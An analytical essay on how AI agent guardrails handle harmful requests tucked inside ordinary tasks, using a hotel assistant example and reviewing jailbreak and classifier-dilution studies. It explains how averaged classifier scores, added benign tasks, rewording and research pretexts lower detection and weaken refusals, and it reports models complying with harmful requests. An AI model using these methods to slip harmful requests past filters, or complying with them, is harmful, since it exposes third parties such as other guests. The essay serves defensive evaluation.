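# Do guardrails on AI agents hold when a harmful request is attached to an ordinary task?

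## Guardrails on AI agents and the requests they are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model controls how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots. Guardrails are safeguards meant to stop an agent from doing what it should not. Some are trained into the model as a tendency to decline certain requests, while others are separate programs around it. Companies usually combine several because, according to the same guide, a single guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection.

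Standard safety tests give an assistant one harmful request and record its response. But people usually give agents several tasks in one message, and one of those may be something the assistant should refuse. A guardrail that stops a harmful request sent alone may not stop the same request when it is sent with ordinary tasks.

Suppose a hotel chain runs a travel assistant for its customers. A user asks it to book a double room for Friday night and, in passing, to look up another guest's home address. The address lookup is a *side request*, an unwanted request that a user attaches to a larger, ordinary one. If the same user asked only for the address in a new conversation, that would be a *direct request*, which is the baseline for comparison. The example is fairly realistic, since OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run all the time on a user's behalf, in September 2026. According to CBS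 News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, the company says they can make travel arrangements.

The assistant can respond in three ways. It can refuse the whole message, which protects the other guest but leaves the customer without a room. It can book the room and look up the address. Or it can book the room and decline to look up the address, as a sensible hotel clerk would. Some guardrails can't produce the third response because of the input they receive.

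### The path of a message

The message first goes through a keyword filter, a rule that blocks text containing listed words or patterns. OpenAI's guide recommends such rules, along with limits on input length, against known threats like prohibited terms. The filter checks only the characters in the message. Blocking the phrase "home address" would be impractical at a hotel, where customers type their own home addresses all day, so the message passes.

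The next guardrail is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores text for harm and blocks it above a threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a typical arrangement in which a model called Jev returned the probability that a prompt was harmful, and the surrounding program blocked any prompt scoring 0.5 or more before it reached the main model. A deployer may add a relevance classifier, which flags off-topic questions. Both kinds of classifier normally return one verdict per message, so they can block or allow the whole hotel message but cannot allow the booking while withholding the address. The ordinary text around the side request may also lower the score.

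According to the guide, an agent built with OpenAI's software kit starts working by default while the input checks are still running, and a failed check then interrupts it. This shortens the user's wait, but it could also let the agent call a tool before the checks finish.

The system prompt is another kind of safeguard. It contains the deployer's instructions, which the model reads before the conversation. The hotel chain might use it to tell the assistant never to disclose anything about other guests. The prompt cannot block a request by itself, so its effect depends on how the model ranks instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context can override. The hotel chain is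 the developer in this ranking, and its system prompt is called a developer message, so its rule should take precedence over a customer's conflicting request. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it.

In practice, this depends on the model. Refusal, in the strict sense, is the model's own trained decision to decline, as distinct from a block by a separate filter. The model has more information than any other layer, because it has access to the system prompt, the conversation and whatever the tools have returned. It can also treat the parts of a message separately. The 2025 *Model Spec* directs a model that cannot fulfil one instruction to say so and then attempt the others. That passage is about limits of ability, not harm, but a model that followed the same approach here would give the hotel customer a room and withhold the address.

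OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models should understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts line by line and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The description of the top-level rules now puts more weight on the exposure of private personal information, which is the risk to the other hotel guest. A specification only sets out aims, however, and the 2025 version acknowledged that OpenAI's production models did not yet fully reflect it.

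If the model goes along with both requests, it issues one tool call to the booking system and another to the guest records. A permission check can allow each call, refuse it or pause it until a human decides. Because the calls arrive separately, the check can let the booking proceed and stop the lookup, but it needs a reason to treat them differently. OpenAI's guide suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. By most of these factors, the harmful lookup looks safer than the booking, because booking a room changes a database and spends money, while looking up an address does neither.

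Asking the user to confirm does not help either. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a page of advice for developers, tells them to keep tool approvals on so that end users can review every operation. That protects a user whom somebody else is trying to exploit, but here the user wants the address and will approve the operation. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes both rules that users set for themselves and a separate check before the agent acts. Only the check could stop a user's own side request. Access control may do more than either. If the assistant's account cannot open other guests' records, the agent cannot get the address with that tool, whatever the model decides, although it might still try a web search.

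The safety classifier may be unreliable on tool calls, though reusing it there would save effort. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a way to intercept agents' actions, argues that a general text classifier's verdict on a command that erases a disk will depend on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the action is irreversible.

The last guardrail is an output check, which examines the reply before the customer sees it. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) treats this as the final verification and includes a component that finds and redacts personal data. Redaction could remove the guest's address and leave the booking confirmation intact, so this layer, too, can separate the harmful request from the ordinary task. But the check may lack context. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the reviewing model received only the reply, without the user's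 question. If a reply contained the addresses of the hotel, the customer and a stranger, such a model would have no good way to tell which one was a leak. With an agent, the check may also come too late, because the assistant could already have emailed the address to someone before writing a reply that doesn't contain it.

### Side requests and their neighbours

Side requests resemble prompt injection, but they come from the user. OpenAI's advice to developers defines prompt injection as untrusted text or data entering an AI system with contents meant to override the system's instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the version that affects agents, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent comes across while doing its job. In the hotel example,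 a line in a room listing might direct the assistant to forward the customer's payment details, making the customer the victim.

Some writers use "prompt injection" more broadly. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, opens with a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries and also asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The essay calls this prompt injection, though no third party is involved and it is a clear example of a side request. The narrower usage is worth keeping because the remedies differ. A defender can reject planted instructions because of where they come from, since text from a web page has no authority to direct the agent. A side request arrives in the user's own message with the user's full authority, so a defender can reject it only because of its content. The new *Model Spec* draws a similar distinction.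 Mowshowitz notes that it lists manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions from users or developers as separate sources of risk.

A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. No single message then contains anything to refuse, and the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. The side request at the hotel, by contrast, is visible from the start. Defences against splitting need a memory of earlier requests, which common tools lack. *AgentTrust* notes that the rules in NeMo Guardrails, a widely known toolkit, rely on keywords or classifiers and do not analyse sequences of steps.

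A request can also be out of scope, meaning outside the job the deployer gave the assistant, whether or not it is harmful. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a question about the height of the Empire State Building. A hotel chain may not want to pay for such answers, but they harm nobody, and a general-purpose assistant should give them. A relevance classifier might well find a request for the guest's home address on topic, since it concerns a hotel and one of its guests, but any assistant would be wrong to hand the address over. A guardrail that checks whether a request is on topic therefore can't replace one that checks for harm.

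### What the measures count

Tests of guardrails often use three rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful result within a stated number of tries. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests the model declines. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests a guardrail blocks.

A filter that stops more harmful prompts can also turn away more safe ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari ran 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 safe ones through a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 1.2% of the safe ones. With a classifier in front of it, the figures were 2.4% and 10.8%. The filter accounted for 24 of the 27 safe prompts that went unanswered, including a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo. A gentler policy blocked prompts outright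 only at scores of 0.9 or more and checked the replies to those between 0.3 and 0.9. It let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and turned away 4.0% of the safe ones. Which policy is better depends on whether the deployer considers it worse to answer a harmful prompt or to turn away a safe one.

The number of attempts and the choice of attack can both change an attack success rate a good deal. In early tests of prompt injection, on a model from October 2024, CAISI found that five planted tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when testers made 25 attempts at each. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the rate close to 100%, so some of the hijacks must have kept failing despite repeated attempts. On the same model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and a newly developed one 81%. Although the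 model is long out of date, both factors still matter when reading such figures.

Refusal is harder to count than it looks. A reply that does not refuse has not necessarily helped: when a coauthor of the Jev study read 40 replies that the automatic count had recorded as answers to harmful prompts, six turned out to be safe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a wider gap for a model without chat training, where a separate judging model labelled only 62% of the non-refusing replies to unsafe prompts as harmful. The reverse error matters more for side requests. The Jev study detected refusals by searching replies for 14 phrases, a cheap and common method. Here is how a detector of that kind would record the possible replies to the hotel message, if each apology or "no" contained one of the listed phrases:

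| What the assistant does | The detector records | Address disclosed? | Room booked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the whole message | Refusal | No | No |
| Books the room, declines the address | Refusal | No | Yes |
| Books the room, gives the address | Answer | Yes | Yes |
| Books the room, apologises, gives the address anyway | Refusal | Yes | Yes |

Three different events get the same label. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses a better procedure, which first asks whether the reply gives usable help toward the harmful goal and considers a refusal label only if it does not. This would label the last row correctly. It would still give the first two rows the same label, because a test made up of direct requests includes no booking that the agent could fail to make.

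A high refusal rate for harmful requests made directly does not show how often an assistant would refuse the same requests attached to ordinary tasks. Suppose an assistant declines 98 of 100 harmful requests made alone. If each is then attached to a booking, the classifier has different text to score and the model has a good reason to start on the task. In an agent, the harm may also lie in a tool call, which someone scoring only the reply would miss. The 98 refusals therefore put no limit on how many of the attached requests would succeed. The effect may also differ between assistants. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), which examines how added harmless tasks change the response to a harmful request, notes that the outcome depends partly on the model. A test that could settle the question for a given assistant would present each request alone and attached, with the same number of tries,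 and record the results for the harmful request and the ordinary task separately.

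## How a filter scores a message with several parts

A filter normally gives one verdict per message, so its decision on the hotel message depends on how it combines what it finds in the booking and in the address request.

### Keyword filters

The crudest method is a keyword filter, which blocks a message if a listed word or pattern appears anywhere in it, regardless of any harmless text around it. If the hotel chain listed "passport number", the filter would block a request for another guest's passport number whether it was sent alone or inside a long booking enquiry.

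Different wording also gets past the rule. A customer can ask for a guest's "travel document details" instead of using the listed phrase, and no list covers every way of asking. As with "home address", the rule would also block customers who mention their own details.

How often lists make this second mistake depends on the words in them. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited a list of sexual terms that developers have used to clean training data. The list removes any text containing one of its terms, "with no attention to context". Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that this list or one of three other automatic filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. Cleaning training data is also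 a different job from screening customers' messages, although a list works the same way in both. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the list accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people but only 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

A filter that checks for listed words is more likely to flag a harmless message by mistake when the message is long. A ten-page itinerary is much more likely than a one-line question to contain a listed word used in an innocent sense.

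Changes of wording affect safety classifiers less. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 models that judge an agent's next tool call, rewording the user's request in six ways while leaving the call unchanged. For general-purpose models, rewording in English changed at most 1.4% more verdicts than a meaningless change of spacing. Part of that stability may have little to do with understanding the request. The strongest model gave identical verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so it must have been relying on the call and the steps before it.

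Classifiers also still react to individual words. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" could trigger them in historical or medical discussions. Newer models do fairly well on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its classifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of these prompts.

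### The mean and its alternatives

A classifier returns a number, so the text around a harmful request can lower the score without removing the request. Fengwei Tian and Ravi Tandon set out a simple model of this in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*. Suppose a message consists of *k* separate tasks, and a classifier gives each one a score *ε* between 0 and 1, which is its estimated probability of being harmful. In the model, the score of the whole message is the mean:

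*r* = (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₖ) / *k*

Tian and Tandon took their scores from Llama Guard 3-8B, an open safety classifier made by Meta. It scored a request for help in evading plagiarism-detection software at 0.9975 and a harmless grammar task at 0.00014. The mean of the two scores is 0.4988. With three harmless tasks instead of one, the mean is 0.2499. A filter that applied a threshold of 0.5 to the mean would therefore block the request on its own but allow it in both longer messages, although the request is equally harmful in each case.

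A filter that averages the scores of a message's parts can miss any harmful request attached to an ordinary task. Each part scores at most 1, so the harmful part of a two-part message adds at most 0.5 to the mean. If the other part scores close to zero, the mean will nearly always fall just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the mean keeps falling as more harmless parts are added, and the filter starts to block more requests that are merely ambiguous.

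Two other rules avoid this problem. The first gives the message the score of its highest-scoring part. Some products already do something similar with long inputs: *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own filter, describes cutting a prompt into chunks and keeping the highest score. The second rule estimates the chance that at least one part is harmful. If the parts are independent, that chance is

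1 − (1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂) … (1 − *ε*ₖ)

Here is how a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would treat the same messages under each rule, along with an invented message in which every part looks slightly suspicious:

| Message | Mean | Highest part | At least one harmful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 0.9975, block | 0.9975, block | 0.9975, block |
| With one harmless task | 0.4988, allow | 0.9975, block | 0.9975, block |
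| With three harmless tasks | 0.2499, allow | 0.9975, block | 0.9975, block |
| Six parts scoring 0.2 each | 0.2000, allow | 0.2000, allow | 0.7379, block |

The last row shows where the two alternatives differ. Six mild suspicions add up to a serious one if they are independent, but the parts of one message rarely are. A novelist asking six questions about a fictional poisoning might score 0.2 on each for the same reason, so the sixth question would add no new evidence. Small scores also accumulate in long messages. The harmless tasks in Tian and Tandon's collection scored 0.0064 on average, and a message with 109 such parts would cross the threshold without containing anything harmful. The highest-part rule doesn't have this problem, but it ignores combinations of small scores, which might matter when somebody has split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces.

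Neither rule can help if the classifier misjudges the harmful part itself. Of the 100 harmful requests that Tian and Tandon scored, one received 0.1 or less on its own. Every rule in the table would have let it through, with or without harmless parts attached.

### The cost of judging parts separately

Suppose a filter blocks a message if its classifier flags any part, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, with independent errors. A message with six harmless parts then gets through only if the classifier is right about all six, which has a probability of 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. The filter would wrongly block the other 5.9% of these messages. With an error rate of 5% per part, it would block 26.5%. It would most often wrongly block customers who put several errands into one message, which is what people use agents for.

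To bring the false-alarm rate for a six-part message back down to 1%, the deployer would need a rate of about 0.17% per part. This requires a higher threshold, which would miss more harmful requests. The classifier in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) caught 88.6% of harmful requests when allowed to flag 10% of safe ones, and 78.6% when allowed to flag 5%. This was the best result of any model in the comparison. The published limits are all well above 0.17%, and detection at 0.17% would presumably be much lower.

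Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but probably overstates how often the filter blocks harmless messages. If a classifier misreads a word, it is likely to misread it in every part where the word appears. Six questions about the same subject would then tend to produce either no false alarms or several at once, and the filter would block fewer than 5.9% of such messages.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how often safe texts are wrongly flagged when a classifier checks them in segments. They surrounded short texts already labeled safe or unsafe with Wikipedia passages, cut the result into segments, and counted the whole text as harmful if the classifier flagged any segment. With segments of 128 words, six classifiers wrongly flagged an average of 17.8% of the safe texts when there were two segments, 35.2% when there were 32, and 57.7% when there were 256. The rate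 at two segments is probably high partly because some of the safe texts came from tests designed to provoke false alarms. Ordinary filler might have caused more false alarms, because the researchers had already removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a group of classifiers flagged on its own.

A more careful version adjusted the segment size to the length of the text. It wrongly flagged 29.4% of safe texts, compared with 16.9% when the same classifiers read each text whole, but it also found many more of the harmful ones. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, splitting scored clearly better. But more than half of the texts in this benchmark were harmful, and almost none of a hotel's messages would be. If one message in a thousand contained a harmful request, a 12.5-point rise in the false positive rate would wrongly block about 125 more messages for each harmful one. The increase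 should be smaller for short messages, which produce few segments, but safe messages would still far outnumber harmful ones.

Splitting a message also removes context that can change what a part means. The question about choking an opponent looks violent unless it follows a sentence about judo. "What's her home address?" can look harmless on its own, but the earlier sentences might show that it refers to a stranger in the next room rather than the customer's own daughter. Scoring parts separately therefore loses some of the information that makes a classifier better than a word list. Overlapping segments help when a cut falls in the middle of a request, but not when the relevant sentence is several paragraphs away.

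### What classifiers do with mixed messages

The averaging model comes from reasoning about the sender and does not describe any measured filter. Tian and Tandon assume that the sender wants only one task, that every task in a fixed collection is equally likely to be that task, and that the rest of the message is filler chosen at random. To someone who sees a message with four tasks, each therefore has a one-in-four chance of being the one the sender wants. The mean is the probability that this task is harmful.

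This calculation is valid under the assumptions, but it is an odd one for a filter to make. The hotel customer wants both the room and the address. To protect the other guest, the filter should estimate the probability that the message contains a harmful request, not the probability that a randomly chosen request from it is harmful. Tian and Tandon note that an attacker may pick tasks by a different rule.

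They also never ran Llama Guard on a combined message. They calculated 0.4988 and 0.2499 from the scores of separate tasks, and a classifier could score the finished message higher or lower. The language models in their experiments often answered combined requests after refusing direct ones, but no filter screened the messages first, so the experiments can't show whether a filter would have stopped them.

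Some real detectors do take a mean, however. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a message. The simplest kind scores each token (a word or a piece of one) and averages the scores. Unlike probabilities, these scores have no upper limit, so a very high one can outweigh a lot of harmless text. But the harmless tokens still pull the average down.

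To prevent dilution in long prompts, Kramár and colleagues designed a probe with several scoring components. Each component keeps only its highest token score, and the probe adds up those scores. Another design averages scores over short windows, ten tokens long by default, and keeps the highest average, so one stray word has less influence than under a pure maximum. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that draw on this research. The engineers evidently regarded dilution as a practical problem, but their explanation of the design does not show how often it occurs.

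Most open safety classifiers, by contrast, are language models that read the whole text and produce a verdict. Nobody has chosen a rule for combining the parts, so the only way to find out how these models behave is to test them. The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested 13 such models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives the percentage of harmful texts that each of four models caught at different lengths, and the percentage of harmless texts each wrongly flagged at 4,096 words.

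| Classifier | Caught at 256 words | At 1,024 | At 4,096 | At 32,768 | Harmless texts flagged at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 19.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 28.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 2.7 |

WildGuard clearly beats Llama Guard on short texts but loses to it at 4,096 words, so a short-text test would mislead someone choosing a classifier for long messages. The two classifiers that hold up best on long texts also flag a fifth or more of the harmless ones. Llama Guard's false positives fell from 7.9% at 256 words to 2.7% at 4,096, which suggests that harmless filler also lowers the scores of innocent passages that look alarming. A stricter setting raises detection but doesn't stop the decline. One version of Qwen3Guard's detection rate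 fell from 87.9% to 33.5% at its strict setting and from 56.5% to 10.3% at its loose one.

Length alone might make a text harder to judge. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed the dilution by filling the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage. Average detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when the filler was Wikipedia text, so dilution by harmless text accounts for most of the loss.

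In the tests, classifiers caught 73.7% of harmful prompts that made up at least half of the text and 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5% of it. Neither the mean nor the highest-part rule reproduces these results. If classifiers responded only to the worst part, adding harmless text would have no effect. If they took a plain average over the words, a threshold of 0.5 would let almost everything through once the harmful passage made up less than half of the text. Some of the detections below 0.5% must be luck, because some models flag harmless texts too, but the detection rate still falls much more gradually than it would under a plain average.

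In effect, Chen and colleagues explain the score as an average with unequal weights. A language model divides a fixed total of attention among the words it reads. Between the shortest and the longest texts, the harmful passage's share fell by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" shrank with it. But in each model, 5% of the components that allocate attention supplied between 28% and 52% of what the harmful passage received. This concentration may be why detection fell slowly. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, detection on texts of 8,192 words or more rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only an equal amount of random filler visible, detection dropped to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come from shortening the text.

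*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that existing classifiers' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as one harmful-looking fragment appeared, which looks less like averaging. Yet several classifiers of this kind also lost accuracy when the decisive passage came early and a lot of harmless text followed. A fragment that sharply raises the score in a short message may therefore go undetected in a long one, and a test that always puts the harmful passage in the same place could give the wrong impression of a filter.

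General-purpose language models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that models asked to pick out harmful sentences found fewer of them when researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a side request, because a customer's message may be only 30 words long. In the test closest to a customer's message, Chen and colleagues used real conversations as filler. Six classifiers caught 68.7% of the harmful texts at 256 words, 59.3% at 512 and 44.0% at 2,048. In *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a moderation filter flagged 71% of harmful requests alone and 32–50% when each was combined with a harmless one. Part of that drop occurred even without any harmless text.

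These results make some loss of detection likely, but they don't show how large it would be for the hotel message. A deployer could measure it with little effort by running the same comparison, with requests alone and attached to a task, on the filter already in service, and including harmless requests to see how false positives change. Long conversations would be worth testing too, because if the filter rereads the whole exchange each time, a request for an address after an hour of holiday planning may be a very small part of the text it scores.

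## What added ordinary work does to the model's own refusal

If the hotel message gets past the filters, the model has to decide what to do about the address. It can book the room and decline the rest, but a model that would refuse the direct request might not refuse when there is also a booking to make.

Tian and Tandon's response experiments in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* seem to show this on a large scale, but much of the apparent effect may come from how they compared direct requests with combined ones.

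### The experiment

Tian and Tandon took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of misuse, including fraud, disinformation and privacy violations. They also chose 50 harmless language tasks, such as translating or rewriting a sentence. A language model, Qwen3-32B, combined each harmful request with one to five of these tasks in a single message. For each request and each number of tasks, it wrote 20 messages, each with a new draw of tasks, for a total of 10,000.

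Seven small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, replied to these messages. Each model also replied once to each of the 100 original requests. A separate classifier judged whether each reply carried out the harmful request.

The published success rates are cumulative, so once any of a request's messages has produced a harmful reply, the request still counts as successful as more tasks are added. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 3% for direct requests to 86% with one added task and 96% with up to five. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same number of parameters but was trained differently after the initial stage, the rate rose from 0% to 35% and then 73%.

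Model size made little difference. With ordinary work added, Qwen3-1.7B complied with 99% of the harmful requests and Qwen3-8B with 97%. Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied with 60% of the direct requests, and this rose to 99% with the added work.

### One try against twenty

The direct request had one try, while each larger size had twenty. The figure for one added task therefore rests on 21 tries per request, and the figure for up to five on 101. If a harmful request had an independent 3% chance of success each time somebody sent it, the chance of at least one success in twenty tries would be

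1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

About 46% of the requests would then succeed without any added work. After 101 tries, about 95% would succeed, almost the same as the 96% that Qwen3-4B reached. The 96% is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of the added tasks.

The 86% is harder to explain this way. If independent tries succeed 3% of the time on average, at most 46% of requests will succeed at least once in twenty tries. The figure would be lower if some requests were easier than others, because more of the successes would be repeats on the same requests. If three requests in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, the total would stay at 3% however many tries were made. So a combined message was probably more likely to work than a direct request.

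How much better is unclear. Three successes in 100 is so few that the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 8.5%. At that rate, twenty independent tries could produce a cumulative success rate of up to 83%. The success rate of a single combined message is even less certain. At least 83 of the 2,000 messages with one added task must have succeeded, or about 4%, but the cumulative figure would be the same if 80% of them had.

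The evidence is weaker still for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. If every request had the same success rate per message, a rate of about 2.1% would be enough to reach 35% in twenty tries. A model with that rate on direct requests would still show no successes in 100 single tries about 12% of the time. The rise from 0% to 35% is therefore suggestive, but it could have happened even if the added tasks had no effect.

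The cumulative success rate can rise steeply without a model's refusals weakening. Gemma-3-4B-PT, another of the seven models, is a base model. It was not trained as an assistant, so it has little or no trained refusal to weaken. Its rate still rose from 19% to 96%, even though its 4,718 blank replies counted as failures.

The classifier's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If it randomly mislabelled 1% of harmless replies as harmful, about 18% of requests would show at least one false success after twenty tries, and 63% after a hundred. The true error rate may be lower, but a test with many tries needs a much more accurate classifier than a test with one.

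### What else changed in the message

A fair baseline would need twenty different wordings of each harmful request with no task attached. Sending the same direct request twenty times would not have fixed the comparison, because the responding models ran at temperature 0, where a model normally gives the same reply to the same message. The twenty combined messages got different replies because their tasks and wording differed.

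Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the rewording. In some of the examples that Tian and Tandon published, the rewriting model gave the sender a respectable purpose, such as academic work, which the direct request lacked. In one, it changed a request for instructions on spreading disinformation into a request to analyse how such campaigns work. A model that refused the direct request might well answer the reworded one, even without an added task.

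*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of a research or educational purpose among the framings that can tip a model towards helping. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested the effect of a stated purpose on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone. The model refused 62% of the requests when they came without an explanation, 33% when the sender gave an innocent reason and 71% when the reason was harmful. These figures are rough because the experiment used only 24 requests and one very small model. The innocent reasons also made helping appropriate, which an academic pretext for fraud does not. Still, giving an innocent reason roughly halved the refusals without any added task.

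Tian and Tandon partly tested the effect of wording by having a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, rewrite the same 10,000 combinations, so that only the wording differed. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, messages written by the smaller model succeeded for 57% of the requests, compared with 73% for those written by the larger one. For Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B the gap was one percentage point, but success rates were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference.

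The added work was also not much like ordinary work. In some published examples, the message refers to a sentence for translation or a chat about restaurants but doesn't include it, so an assistant could not have completed the task. The hotel customer, by contrast, actually wants a room, and the assistant can book one. The experiment also didn't record whether the models completed the harmless tasks, so we can't tell how often a model did what the sensible hotel clerk would do.

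### The best reply and the average reply

A second measure from the same experiment points the other way. Another model graded how fully each reply carried out the harmful request, on a scale from 0 for a refusal, a deflection or an answer to the harmless tasks only, up to 1 for complete fulfilment. These are averages over all replies, successful or not:

| Responding model | Direct request | One added task | Five added tasks |
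|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.112 |

For all six models, average fulfilment was lower with added tasks than without them. This was also true with two, three and four tasks.

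The two measures are compatible because one uses the highest-scoring of many replies and the other uses the average. Suppose a direct request gets a vague answer, which scores 0.25 and counts as a failure. The same request is then sent in twenty combined messages. Eighteen get refusals, which score 0, and two get full answers, which score 1. The average falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but the request now counts as a success.

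A hotel customer who asks for the address once, in passing, gets roughly the average reply, while someone who keeps rewriting the message until it works gets the best one. The experiment gives deployers good reason to worry about users who keep rewriting, but much less reason to think that mentioning a booking helps a customer who asks once get the address.

However, the lower averages do not show that the models refused more often. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, so a model that answered six tasks had less room for the harmful one. The rewriting may also have made some requests milder, and a reply to a milder request would score poorly against the original.

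The two graders also disagreed a good deal. The classifier found no harmful replies among Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's 100 answers to direct requests, yet the same answers averaged 0.098 for fulfilment. For Mistral, the classifier counted 60 of the 100 direct replies as harmful, but even if the other 40 scored zero for fulfilment, those 60 averaged only 0.39. A drop of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily come from quirks of the grader. Mistral's drop from 0.233 to 0.106 is harder to explain that way.

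### A fairer comparison

A test would need five kinds of message to isolate the effect of added work. All five would be built from the same harmful requests and harmless tasks, and each would get the same number of tries.

| Message | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The harmful request in its original wording | The baseline |
| The request reworded, with no added task | The effect of rewording |
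| The reworded request plus harmless text that asks for nothing | The effect of extra length |
| The reworded request plus an ordinary task of the same length | The effect of having other work to do |
| The ordinary task alone | How often the model wrongly refuses it or fails at it, and how often the grader sees harm where there is none |

The difference between the fourth and third rows is the number that matters for side requests. Testers may leave out the last row because it contains nothing harmful, but without it they can't tell whether a model declined the address or handles long messages badly.

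By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 750 independent messages of each kind to distinguish a 3% success rate from a 6% one. The 100 direct requests are therefore too few. The 2,000 combined messages at each size might be enough, depending on how similar the replies to the same request tend to be.

In an older experiment, reported in *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 32 harmful requests once per condition on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models available. When sent alone, 3% of the requests succeeded with GPT-4 and none with Claude. When each was placed among three unrelated harmless requests, 44% succeeded with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude. The researchers labelled the replies by hand, so the classifier errors discussed above are less of a concern.

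Repetition can't explain a gap that large. The surrounding text was also the same for every harmful request, so no rewriting model could have softened some of them. But Wei and colleagues arranged the harmless requests to disguise the harmful one, which a customer asking in passing would not do.

How the harmless and harmful parts were combined seems to have mattered a lot. When the message contained one ordinary request, which the sender then withdrew, the harmful request succeeded 19% of the time with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude. When the harmless part was a set of poems, it succeeded 12% of the time with each model. The low rate with the poems suggests that ordinary work does not weaken refusal just by being present.

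Wei and colleagues counted a reply that answered only the harmless requests as a refusal, so their figures don't distinguish a model that declines only the harmful request from one that refuses everything. In 2024 other researchers built an automated attack that also relied on distraction. Models have changed a great deal since then, so neither result is a good guide to how often a current model would fail.

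### Why refusal might weaken

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, and both could apply to side requests. The first is that a model's objectives can compete, because training rewards it both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones. A model that refused the entire hotel message would fail a customer with a legitimate booking, so its training to be helpful might lead it to comply with the harmful request too.

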